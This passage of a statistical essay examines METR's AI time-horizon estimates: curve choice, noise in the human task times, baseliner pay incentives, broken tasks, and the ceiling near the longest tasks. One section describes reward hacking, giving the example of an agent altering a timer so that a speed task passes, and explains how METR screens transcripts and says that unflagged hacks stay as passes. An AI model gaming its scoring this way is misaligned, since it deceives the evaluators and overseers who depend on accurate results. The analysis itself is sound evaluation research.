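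Most of the improvement comes from models in the middle of the range, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the evidence is clear only when all 26 are pooled. For the strongest models the three fitted curves nearly coincide. So the reanalysis supports the shared slope, which lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon in Barry's comparison, but it gives little reason to revise the strongest models' estimates further.

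### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the suite but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for the models. A straight line therefore gets the success rates on either side of the flat stretch wrong. The effect is largest for six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which account for variation in which tasks are sampled but not for the choice of curve.

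The flat stretch also means that the same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which f equals α/β, so a model needs a considerable gain in ability to reach a longer time horizon where f is steep, but only a small one to cross the stretch where f is nearly flat. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. In their fit, models with time horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have similar chances of success at every task length they plotted, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

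METR's published figures are a better measure of ability than of time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores α from their item response model, rescaled them with two constants and compared them with the logarithms of METR's time horizons. The two matched almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be perfect). METR's figures match the time horizons from the same item response model less closely.

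This is possible because a model's ability score depends on its results on all 228 tasks, and the flat stretch covers only part of the suite. A straight line is accurate enough overall to rank the models and space them correctly. The errors arise when the line is used to convert ability into minutes, mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, so the minute labels in the middle of METR's chart are off. Equal distances on the chart still correspond to roughly equal gains in ability, where a given gain multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f is not really a straight line, METR's figures are still valuable as ability scores but should not be called time horizons.

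They don't dispute the exponential growth. For the sake of the analysis, they also assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate.

### Success on tasks longer than 30 hours

Barry's test and Nguyen and Fithian's both hold out tasks from the same suite. They show which curve best predicts results on more tasks of the same kind and length. Neither can show which curve is right above 30 hours, because there were no results there to hold out. Here is what three of Barry's curves predict for Opus 4.6, calculated from the estimates in the earlier table:

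| Human time of task | Logistic, separate slope | Logistic, shared slope | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% | 32% |
| 300 hours | 13% | 5% | 3% |

At four hours the curves agree to within a percentage point. At 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work, the logistic curve with a separate slope predicts more than four times as many successes as the Weibull curve, even though the two did about equally well in Barry's test.

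The score for a time horizon estimate depends only on which tasks are shorter than the estimate and which are longer. If no task is longer than 30 hours, estimates of 40 hours and 400 hours for the same model get the same score.

Nguyen and Fithian's spline cannot show what happens beyond the longest tasks in the data either, because it is built to continue as a straight line there. They see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks will follow the roughly straight relation found so far, and they sketch a hypothetical f with another flat stretch beyond one day. If METR added tasks in such a stretch and kept fitting a straight line, a small gain in ability could appear as a large jump in the time horizon. Where f is steep, a large gain could appear as a small increase. Checks on the linear fit would not reveal either error.

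METR's November update, TH2, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human completion time whenever a suite adds longer tasks, and reading the time horizons alongside that plot.

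## Errors in the human times and in the pass marks

All of these curves depend on the same two inputs, a human time for each task and a pass or fail for each attempt. METR's calculation treats both as exact, but many of the human times are probably wrong by a factor of two or more, and a run can fail or pass for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability.

### How far off the human times are

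Skilled people differ a lot in how long they take to do the same task. In METR's March note, Barry treats each successful baseline as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimates the typical size of that factor from tasks that several people completed. On his estimate, 80% of single baselines are within a factor of about three of the true length, so a two-hour task would usually get a time between 40 minutes and six hours. Averaging reduces the error. On the same figures, the geometric mean of four baselines would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time.

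Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as having no usable baseline. The human time for these tasks is usually an expert's estimate rather than an average of measured times. Barry checked such estimates on tasks that were estimated first and later successfully baselined. He found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which implies that about half were wrong by more than a factor of two.

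The estimates still in use may be even less accurate. Barry could only check estimates for tasks that somebody eventually completed, whereas METR uses estimates mainly for tasks that nobody completed or nobody tried, which are probably harder to judge. But the baselines in the comparison are noisy too, so expert error may not explain the whole gap.

Most of the long tasks have estimated human times, and the best models' time horizons depend heavily on these tasks. In TH1.1, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but five of them have measured times, down from six in the original suite. METR also revised the human times of 26 older tasks in that update.

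### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded

Even if overestimates of task length are as common as underestimates, they don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest estimates, because a task can get into that group either by being long or by having its length overestimated.

Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that truly take four hours and five that truly take 16, and experts estimate all of them with as much noise as Barry found. About four of the four-hour tasks will get an estimate of 16 hours or more, and so will two or three of the 16-hour tasks. More than half of the tasks listed at 16 hours or more will then actually be four-hour tasks. This happens because the suite has many more medium tasks than very long ones, and Cotra notes that METR's suite does too.

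Suppose a model has a true 50% time horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1. It passes two thirds of its attempts at the four-hour tasks and one third at the 16-hour tasks. It passes about 53% of its attempts at the tasks listed at 16 hours or more. Anyone using the listed times would conclude that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, twice the true value.

Weaker models fail nearly all of these tasks whatever their true length, so the errors at the top of the list hardly affect these models' results. Barry found that noise in the human times did not substantially change the 50% time horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5.

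The noise lowers the 80% time horizon for models of all strengths. Some hard tasks are listed as short, and the model fails them. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 95% success adds 3.0 to the penalty in the fit, while a pass on a task where it predicts 40% adds only 0.9. Long tasks listed as short therefore influence the fit more than short tasks listed as long, and the curve flattens to fit them. A flatter curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, as happened with METR's old penalty on the slope.

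### Estimating the effect of the noise

Nobody can take the noise out of the human times, but it is easy to put more in. A statistical method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", measures what the extra noise does and then projects the trend backwards to no noise at all. Barry applied it to METR's data in four steps:

1. Set the amount of noise already in the data. On the scale of natural logarithms, Barry put the standard deviation at 0.78 for a single baseline, 0.78/√n for the mean of n baselines and 1.05 for an estimate. The SWAA tasks, which METR timed differently, count as noiseless.
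2. Multiply each human time by a random factor that adds λ times the existing variance. With λ = 1, the times contain twice as much noise variance as before. Barry made 200 such datasets for each value of λ.
3. Fit the usual curve to each dataset and divide the resulting time horizon by the original one.
4. Fit the formula exp(kλ) to these ratios, where k is the only unknown, and evaluate it at λ = −1. The total noise variance is proportional to 1 + λ, so this is the point at which it would be zero.

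Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon came out at 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original figure of just under 12 hours. This implies that doubling the noise variance had raised the time horizon by about 57% on average.

The size of the correction is very uncertain. When Barry doubled the noise, the middle 95% of the simulated results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Projecting that range backwards gives anything from no correction to a 60% cut, and Barry can't rule out any value in between. For leading models in general, the March note gives a rough guess of a 30% cut at the 50% success rate and a 20% increase at the 80% success rate, where any increase from 0 to 50% is plausible.

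The last step is also partly guesswork, because there are no data with less noise than METR's. The exponential formula puts Opus 4.6 at 12 hours with the existing noise and about 19 hours with twice as much. A straight line through those two points would give about five hours at zero noise, instead of the formula's seven and a half.

Barry combined SIMEX with several of the alternative curves, and repeated the exercise without the tasks that METR has made public. These are the corrected time horizons for Opus 4.6, with the change that SIMEX made to each:

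| Curve | 50%, all tasks | 80%, all tasks | 50%, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope (METR's method) | 7h 38m (−36%) | 1h 16m (+9%) | 5h 20m (−26%) |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7h 4m (−37%) | 1h 25m (+11%) | 5h 9m (−26%) |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7h 51m (−6%) | 1h 30m (−6%) | 5h 36m (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6h 49m (−39%) | 1h 14m (+9%) | 5h 13m (−30%) |

Before the correction, the shared slope gave a much lower 50% time horizon than the other three curves. Afterwards all four are within about an hour of one another. Much of the noise's effect seems to come from flattening Opus 4.6's own curve, and a slope shared with every other model is harder to flatten. The shared slope and SIMEX therefore correct largely the same problem, and it would be a mistake to add their reductions together. Together they lower the estimate by about 35%, slightly less than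 the 36% from SIMEX alone. (The method broke down for the LOESS curve, which in some of the simulations never fell to 50%.)

In a cruder check that avoids extrapolation, Barry lowered every human time above eight hours to eight, on the grounds that several tasks very probably do take at least that long. The 50% time horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, while those of older models, and 80% time horizons, changed less. Some models still had 50% time horizons above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that the high figures are not due to a few wildly overestimated tasks. This is reassuring about the 30-hour estimates, but the cap does not correct errors in times below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six.

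### Failed attempts and shared errors

METR's confidence intervals leave out errors in the human times. In a reanalysis posted on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler included these errors, allowing for the small number of baselines per task and for tasks that no human completed. The intervals for the time horizons became 14% wider. The increase is modest because independent errors on many tasks partly cancel out, and because the choice of tasks already made the intervals wide. Widening the intervals does not remove the upward bias that SIMEX tries to correct.

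An error shared by all the human times is more serious. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error as large as the typical spread between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6's anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Barry's figures imply nearly the same spread, with a standard deviation of 0.78, or a factor of about 2.2. There is no direct evidence that the shared error is this large, but the spread within the group doesn't measure how far the group as a whole is from other engineers.

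ErnestScribbler also counted the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Suppose two people complete a task in two hours and a third gives up after five. METR records two hours, but the third person's attempt suggests that the task can take some people more than five hours. Similarly, a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends is known to have survived at least that long. Counting the failures this way raised the time horizons by 28–47%.

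METR anticipated the direction of this change in its January note and defended leaving the failures out, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. For example, if someone works for five hours and then misreads the submission instructions, their failure isn't evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. An increase of 28–47% is too large if many failures were of this kind, but METR's human times are too short if most people gave up because the task was hard.

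The corrections for failures and for noise move the estimate in opposite directions. Applying both, a 36% cut and an increase of 28–47%, would put Opus 4.6 at roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to the published 12. This is only a rough indication because the two analyses used different methods, but it shows why applying just one correction could make the estimate worse.

### Who the baseliners were

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the sharpest criticism of how METR chose and paid its "baseliners", the people who provide its baselines. Witkin concludes that the human times are too long, "possibly by quite a lot", and that nobody can fix the graph.

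METR found the baseliners for HCAST mainly through its employees' professional networks. These baseliners typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR's 2025 paper used 286 successful ones for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Some people did several tasks, so the baselines are not independent. Witkin argues that such a small group from one social circle can't represent software engineers, let alone humans in general.

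This is a fair objection to the precision of the human times, but it doesn't show that they are too long. Well-educated people from METR's network may be faster than the average engineer, and if so, recruiting them would make the times too short.

Witkin's complaint about pay does suggest that the human times are too long. Baseliners earned $50–100 an hour, so working slowly earned them more. METR also paid two bonuses based on the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. Everyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by that average, and the fastest person also received their full rate multiplied by it. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone on $100 an hour could earn an extra $400 by being fastest, or $100 by taking an hour longer. Slowing down by an hour would therefore earn them more only if it reduced their chance of coming first by less than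 25 percentage points. With about three competitors per task, this would apply to people who already expected to lose, and they may well have been a majority.

Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's own 2025 paper. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. In a separate test on real issues from METR's code, the code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the baseliners.

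That ratio probably doesn't apply to the whole suite, because METR designed most of the tasks to need little background knowledge, while the maintainers were working on code they knew well. If it did apply, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would become between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of a maintainer's time. Still, the test shows that these figures depend heavily on who is timed.

METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it appeared, but it accepts some of the same points in its other publications. Its page of current estimates says that the human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. However, METR intends its time horizons to describe a newcomer to the project, so the gap between newcomers and maintainers is not a measurement error under its definition. It becomes an error when a reader takes "12 hours" to mean 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

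The January note acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. It says that different reasonable conventions for human times could change the time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency between tasks mattered most. Witkin doubts that the times are consistent, and suspects that specialists would reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones.

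More and better baselines would settle much of this, but they are expensive. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) criticized the 2025 paper. Kwa replied that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, and had already spent over $150,000 on baselining.

### Runs that fail for the wrong reason

A model can fail a task it is able to do. The instructions may leave out something essential, the scoring code may reject a correct answer, or the server may crash halfway through. A run also fails if the model uses up its token budget (the limit on how much text it may process and produce) before finishing. A budget that is too small probably does the most harm on long tasks, where strong models need the most tokens.

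METR tries to remove such failures before calculating a time horizon. It first runs the model on a small development set of tasks, where staff choose a scaffold and fix problems that cause spurious failures, and then runs the main test set. In theory the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process, including the review of suspicious passes, usually takes at least one to two weeks.

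METR was able to measure the effect of the test software when it switched from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the original task suite, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Some of these differences were due to chance. But GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had significantly higher average scores with Vivaria, and METR suspects Vivaria's prompts or scaffold suited them better. On the new suite, the two systems gave nearly identical time horizons for the three models METR compared, so the choice of software is probably now a minor source of error.

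Faulty tasks have been a bigger problem. METR removed 15 of the original suite's 170 tasks for TH1.1 and changed the definition of another 40, almost a third of the suite in total. METR says it generally made these changes because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or the task was easy to reward-hack. These tasks had already been used in the 2025 paper, so it would be surprising if the 73 tasks METR added had no such faults.

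A false failure on a long task lowers the model's 50% time horizon. But a false failure on a very short task has the same effect as the lapses described earlier, so a broken three-second task can make the best model look better.

### Runs that pass for the wrong reason

Reward hacks are the best-known kind of false pass. An agent that has to make a program run faster, for example, might alter the timer instead. The recorded run time falls, and the scoring code records a pass.

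To catch these runs, METR searches the transcripts for keywords and uses language models to look for suspicious behaviour. Staff also flag runs by hand. Several human reviewers then examine each flagged run and decide whether to change its score. Any hack that isn't flagged stays in the data as a pass. The reviewers also have to judge whether a run was clever problem-solving or cheating, and this decision is partly arbitrary when the instructions don't make the difference clear.

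METR's page gives only each model's re-scored time horizon, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers' decisions changed it. A test in METR's March note gives some idea how much a few passes on long tasks can matter. Barry was looking for another kind of false pass, in which a model has seen the solution during training. Thirty-four of the 228 tasks are public along with their solutions, including all five from RE-Bench, though METR asks developers not to train on them.

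When Barry left these 34 tasks out, most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5–10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor:

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
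| Write a program that uses a model to solve coding problems | 25% | 100% |
| Find a scaling law from small experiments | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

These passes appear to be genuine. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them, and the model also does well on other optimization tasks. But if the passes had been reward hacks that the reviewers missed, the estimate would have been several hours too high.

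The test also bears on Witkin's claim that training data have contaminated METR's results. Witkin identified 35 of the original suite's 46 HCAST families and found that 11 contained tasks with public solutions and another ten contained tasks that were public without their solutions. Models may have memorized some of these, but most 50% time horizons barely change without the public tasks, so memorization can hardly explain the high estimates in general. This is less clear at 80%, where many recent models did somewhat worse on the private tasks alone.

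Some passes are misleading even though the agent did not cheat. Automatic tests check only what their author thought of, and METR reports that AI agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly organized or documented for anyone to want it.

An error in setting up a test can make it easier for every model. Suppose an evaluator tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, and mistakenly gives them a password they were supposed to find. A model that takes over the network has not cheated, so a reviewer has no reason to mark it down, but it has passed an easier test than the evaluator designed. Re-scoring can't correct that. The evaluator would have to rerun the test without the password to find out how much it helped.

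### Why a few broken tasks rule out a 99% time horizon

An error rate of 2% barely affects the 50% time horizon. But if errors make 2% of tasks at every length impossible to pass, no model can reach a 99% success rate even on tasks of a few seconds, so every 99% time horizon would be zero.

The damage grows steadily with the level of reliability. For a model with a true 50% time horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the broken tasks would have these effects:

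| Success rate | True time horizon | With 2% of tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 11.2 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 95% | 5.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | none |

METR's usual formula would hide the problem because it fits a logistic curve, which always approaches 100% on short enough tasks and so gives a positive 99% time horizon whatever the data are. That number would depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's performance. In a suite of 228 tasks, four or five broken ones make up about 2%.

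## What happens when models outgrow the longest tasks

METR can't measure a 99% time horizon because it has too few flawless short tasks. It has also struggled to measure the 50% time horizon of the strongest models because it has too few long tasks. An estimate is well constrained only when the suite includes both shorter tasks that the model usually passes and longer tasks that it usually fails. In 2026 the best models began to pass most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, which left METR with few failures to set an upper bound on their time horizons.

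### Why the fit needs failures

Suppose a model passes 90% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks and 20% at 300-hour tasks. If success falls steadily with task length, its 50% time horizon must be between 16 and 300 hours, whatever the shape of the curve. METR's formula would give an estimate of just under 100 hours.

Without the 300-hour tasks, the time horizon is still above 16 hours, but how far above depends on the slope. It is 144 hours with a slope of 1 and about 620 hours with a slope of 0.6. Results on shorter tasks give some idea of the slope, but curves that agree closely on those tasks can differ widely on longer ones, as Opus 4.6's did.

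Tasks that a model nearly always passes also carry little information about its time horizon. If the slope β is known, and the model has the same chance p of passing each of n independent tasks, the standard error of log h is roughly

1/(β√(n × p(1 − p)))

With a slope of 0.6, estimating a time horizon to within a factor of two in either direction takes about 90 tasks if the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. It takes about 250 tasks if the chance is 90%, and more than 2,000 if it is 99%.

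If the model passes every task, h has no finite estimate. Raising h always raises the predicted chance of a pass, so it always improves the fit to a perfect record. A curve that drops vertically just beyond the longest task would fit the results perfectly, and so would one that drops vertically at a million hours. The fitting software may still return a number, but it will only be the point where the search stopped.

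*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar case from September 2026, on a different suite. "No-CoT" means the model must answer immediately, without writing out a chain of thought. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the suite's 37 benchmarks. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, its fitted time horizon was 2.5 hours, but the 95% interval had a lower bound of 13 minutes and no upper bound.

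The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. The estimate fell from 150 minutes to 19. They also varied the number of imaginary benchmarks, with the shortest always at two hours:

| Imaginary benchmarks, all failed | Median of the bootstrap results | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper end |
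| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

The bottom of the interval hardly moves because it depends mainly on real results, while the top depends almost entirely on failures the researchers made up. One reader objected that the fitted curve didn't predict these failures. The reply was that the curve isn't informative when the model passes nearly everything, and that nobody would expect a model to do days of work without writing out any reasoning.

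That seems reasonable for this test, especially as Astra still failed many short sudoku and crossword questions. But the data don't determine how many imaginary benchmarks to use, and going from one to 20 changes the median by a factor of four. The same method would be much harder to defend for METR's suite, where models can write out their reasoning and use a computer for hours, and nobody knows in advance which 100-hour software tasks they would fail.

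### Thin coverage of long tasks

METR was short of long tasks well before models reached the end of its suite. In December 2025, one critic counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, although the leading models' time horizons had grown within that range during the year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimated time horizon was 59 minutes, had passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours but none of its attempts at the six tasks of two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity puzzles.

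The critic argued that one or two extra passes in this range would significantly raise a model's time horizon. METR had also published a short description of each task, so a developer could raise its model's score, deliberately or not, by training on similar tasks. The critic recovered roughly the same exponential trend from each model's overall pass rate and a fixed slope of 0.7, and concluded that the trend followed almost automatically from the logistic curve.

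A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic curve wasn't responsible for the trend. Many other curves fit the results reasonably well, and the researcher still found exponential growth after replacing the logistic curve with a hastily fitted straight line. This reply addresses the last of the three objections but not the shortage of tasks. METR conceded the shortage in its January note, writing that the suite's size was originally fine but was becoming a problem because it had too few tasks over two hours.

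A shortage of mid-length tasks in a suite does less damage than a shortage of long ones. If a model reliably passes tasks shorter than one hour and reliably fails tasks longer than four, its time horizon is somewhere in between, even if the suite has no tasks in that range. The estimate can be wrong by at most a factor of four. If a model reliably passes even the longest tasks, the suite sets a lower bound on its time horizon but no upper bound, so the estimate could be too low by any amount.

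Longer tasks are expensive to add. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to quit their jobs to take part.

### METR's estimates from January to May 2026

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon of any model, at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January note, the author admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. When METR released TH1.1 a week later, it warned that even the larger suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

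Opus 4.6 came out the following month. In its report on the period up to February, METR called the new suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models were close to passing all its tasks. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In April another METR researcher said that TH1.1 could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's actual time horizon.

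Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably, according to Cotra, who works at METR. (Earlier counts of 31 long tasks include those of exactly eight hours, such as the five from RE-Bench.) If METR made its usual eight attempts at each task, and "reliably" means passing all eight, then Opus 4.6 passed each of the other ten tasks it solved between one and seven times. Its average success rate on the 19 tasks could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 67%. The clearest evidence of an upper limit comes from the five tasks it never solved, but some of those could be faulty.

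Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, was the next model to lead METR's chart. In May, METR gave the model a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR added the model to its page of current estimates on May 8, along with a notice that read, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

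METR's figures for earlier and later models show where the uncertainty grew. The last two columns give the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval, as a factor:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Factor down to the bottom | Factor up to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9 | 1.8 |
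| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The first three rows are TH1.1 estimates from January, before METR corrected the penalty on the slope. In every row, the lower bound of the interval is about half the estimate. The upper bound is about twice the estimate for the older models, but much higher than that for the last two.

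The upper limit of Mythos Preview's range is lower than that of Opus 4.6, even though its estimate is higher. Both limits are well beyond the longest task, so they depend on the slopes of the fitted curves. Mythos Preview may have failed fewer easy tasks, which would make its curve steeper and reduce its upper limit. The difference doesn't mean that METR had better evidence against a very long time horizon for Mythos Preview.

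The 16-hour mark in the notice also isn't a sharp boundary. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, below that mark, but it had the widest interval in the table.

Nguyen and Fithian note that the TH1.1 chart ended with Mythos Preview. METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. Its policy is to publish once it has an estimate it can stand behind, but it also says it has limited capacity and skips some models, so the missing estimates aren't necessarily due to the task-length limit. TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November, added much longer tasks.

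### What five long tasks can establish

Suppose a model passes all five of the tasks that take 16 hours or more, and that these tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. A model with a true success rate of 55% on that pool would pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). Passing all five is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%.

One failure makes a big difference. The probability of passing at least four out of five is

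5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

which is about 5% when p is 34%. A model that passed four of the five tasks might therefore fail about two thirds of the tasks in the pool.

If all five tasks take 16 hours and the slope is 0.6, a success rate of 55% corresponds to a time horizon of about 22 hours, and a rate of 34% to about five and a half hours. The results do very little to limit the estimate from above. Four passes out of five are compatible with a success rate of up to 99%, or a time horizon of more than 30,000 hours, which is about 16 years of full-time work. Five passes out of five are compatible with a 100% success rate, and so with a time horizon of any length.

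METR's intervals are much narrower than this because the fit also uses the other 223 tasks. But those tasks are all shorter than 16 hours, so the fit relies on the curve to relate them to longer tasks.

More attempts at the same five tasks would hardly help. To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is at least 80%, METR would need 14 independent tasks with no failures, or 29 to show that it is at least 90%.

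### How a few tasks changed Opus 4.6's estimate

Real results show the same sensitivity. METR found in its March note that leaving out the 34 public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of four RE-Bench tasks.

On those four tasks, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by the equivalent of fewer than three full passes. The success rate rose from 0% to 83% on a public HCAST task in symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits data).

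The five RE-Bench tasks, all about optimization, affect the estimate so much because they are among only 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. A suite with 300 long tasks could include five like these without much effect on the estimate.

Neither figure is a mistake, and METR's note says using only private tasks would also have been reasonable. Its author, Barry, suspects the difference just shows how much a few tasks can change a result, and considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in time horizons. Both estimates are inside the published interval, but a reader who saw only one would get a quite different idea of the model depending on which it was.

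### What METR can and can't conclude near the ceiling

Ranking the top models becomes difficult. Opus 4.6's interval contains all of Mythos Preview's. That overlap alone doesn't make the two models indistinguishable, because both were tested on the same tasks. But METR wrote in a January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Comparing two models task by task is more precise, but it also fails when both models pass every task, because they tie even if one of them could do tasks ten times longer. Opus 4.6 never passed five of Cotra's 19 long tasks and passed ten others only some of the time, so the 19 tasks could measure only a limited improvement by a better model.

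There was also some confusion about which model METR had measured. Barry points out that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which seems to have been notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April. METR's page labels the model "early", but a reader could easily miss the word.

METR's result also did little to settle a disagreement between forecasters. Donahue (2026) compared 19 models' general capability scores with their METR time horizons and predicted, before METR's evaluation, that Mythos Preview would reach about 16 hours. Another forecast, based on a different capability index, put Mythos Preview almost three doublings above Opus 4.6's 12 hours, at 87 hours.

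The first forecast matches METR's figure, while the second is outside METR's interval. But with a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour time horizon would pass half of 16-hour tasks, and one with an 87-hour time horizon would pass 73%. With five such tasks, the two forecasts differ by about one pass. The 26 tasks that take between eight and 16 hours provide more evidence, but most of their human times are estimates. If the launched version was much better than the one METR tested, the second forecast could have been closer for that version.

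Even checking whether a forecast has come true becomes hard. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 already contained that entire range, so the measurement was consistent with a time horizon far below the forecast or well above it.

The ceiling matters most when someone wants to show that a model can't do something. METR prioritizes evaluations for assessing the risks of AI autonomy, where a developer might want to argue that a model can't yet carry out a week-long project alone. That argument was easy to make for GPT-4, which failed most of the suite's many tasks longer than a few minutes. But the suite has no 40-hour tasks, so it can't directly test the claim for a model near the ceiling. Even if a model failed all five of the tasks over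 16 hours, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 45%.

METR can still use the long tasks a model passes to set a lower limit on what it can do. Cotra reasoned this way in March. Opus 4.6 had passed tasks of more than eight hours, and AI agents had built very large programs from precise specifications, so Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after another ten months of progress. Cotra raised the end-of-year guess to over 100 hours, but doubted that METR would be able to create tasks long enough to check it.

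METR's interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, which is a safer minimum than 16 hours, although the phrase "at least 16 hours" is easy to mistake for a lower limit. Even 8.5 hours is not a formal bound on the total error, because the interval treats the human times as exact. If the longest tasks take people less time than METR lists, as is likely, the minimum should be lower too.

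## How errors and changes of task set alter the measured rate of progress

An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, but one that grows with ability does, because it changes the slope of METR's trend line.

With only two models, the tilt is easy to calculate. Let D be the true doubling time, T the time between the two releases, and k the factor by which the measurement overstates the newer model relative to the older one. The measured doubling time is then

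T/(T/D + log₂ k)

Suppose the true doubling time is four months and the measurement overstates only the newest model's result, by 20%, which is about how far off METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was. One year contains three doublings and the error adds 0.26 of a doubling, so the measured doubling time is 12/3.26, or about 3.7 months. Over two years the error adds the same 0.26 to six doublings, which gives 3.8 months. The same error shortens the measured doubling time more when progress is slow. With a true doubling time of seven months, the measured figure over one year would be 6.1 months.

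METR fits its trend line to more than two models, so an error in one model's measurement has less effect on the result. If ten models came out at even intervals over the year and only the last model's measurement was 20% too high, the fitted doubling time would be 3.8 months. If the error instead grew steadily from zero to 20% across the ten models, the doubling time would again be 3.7 months.

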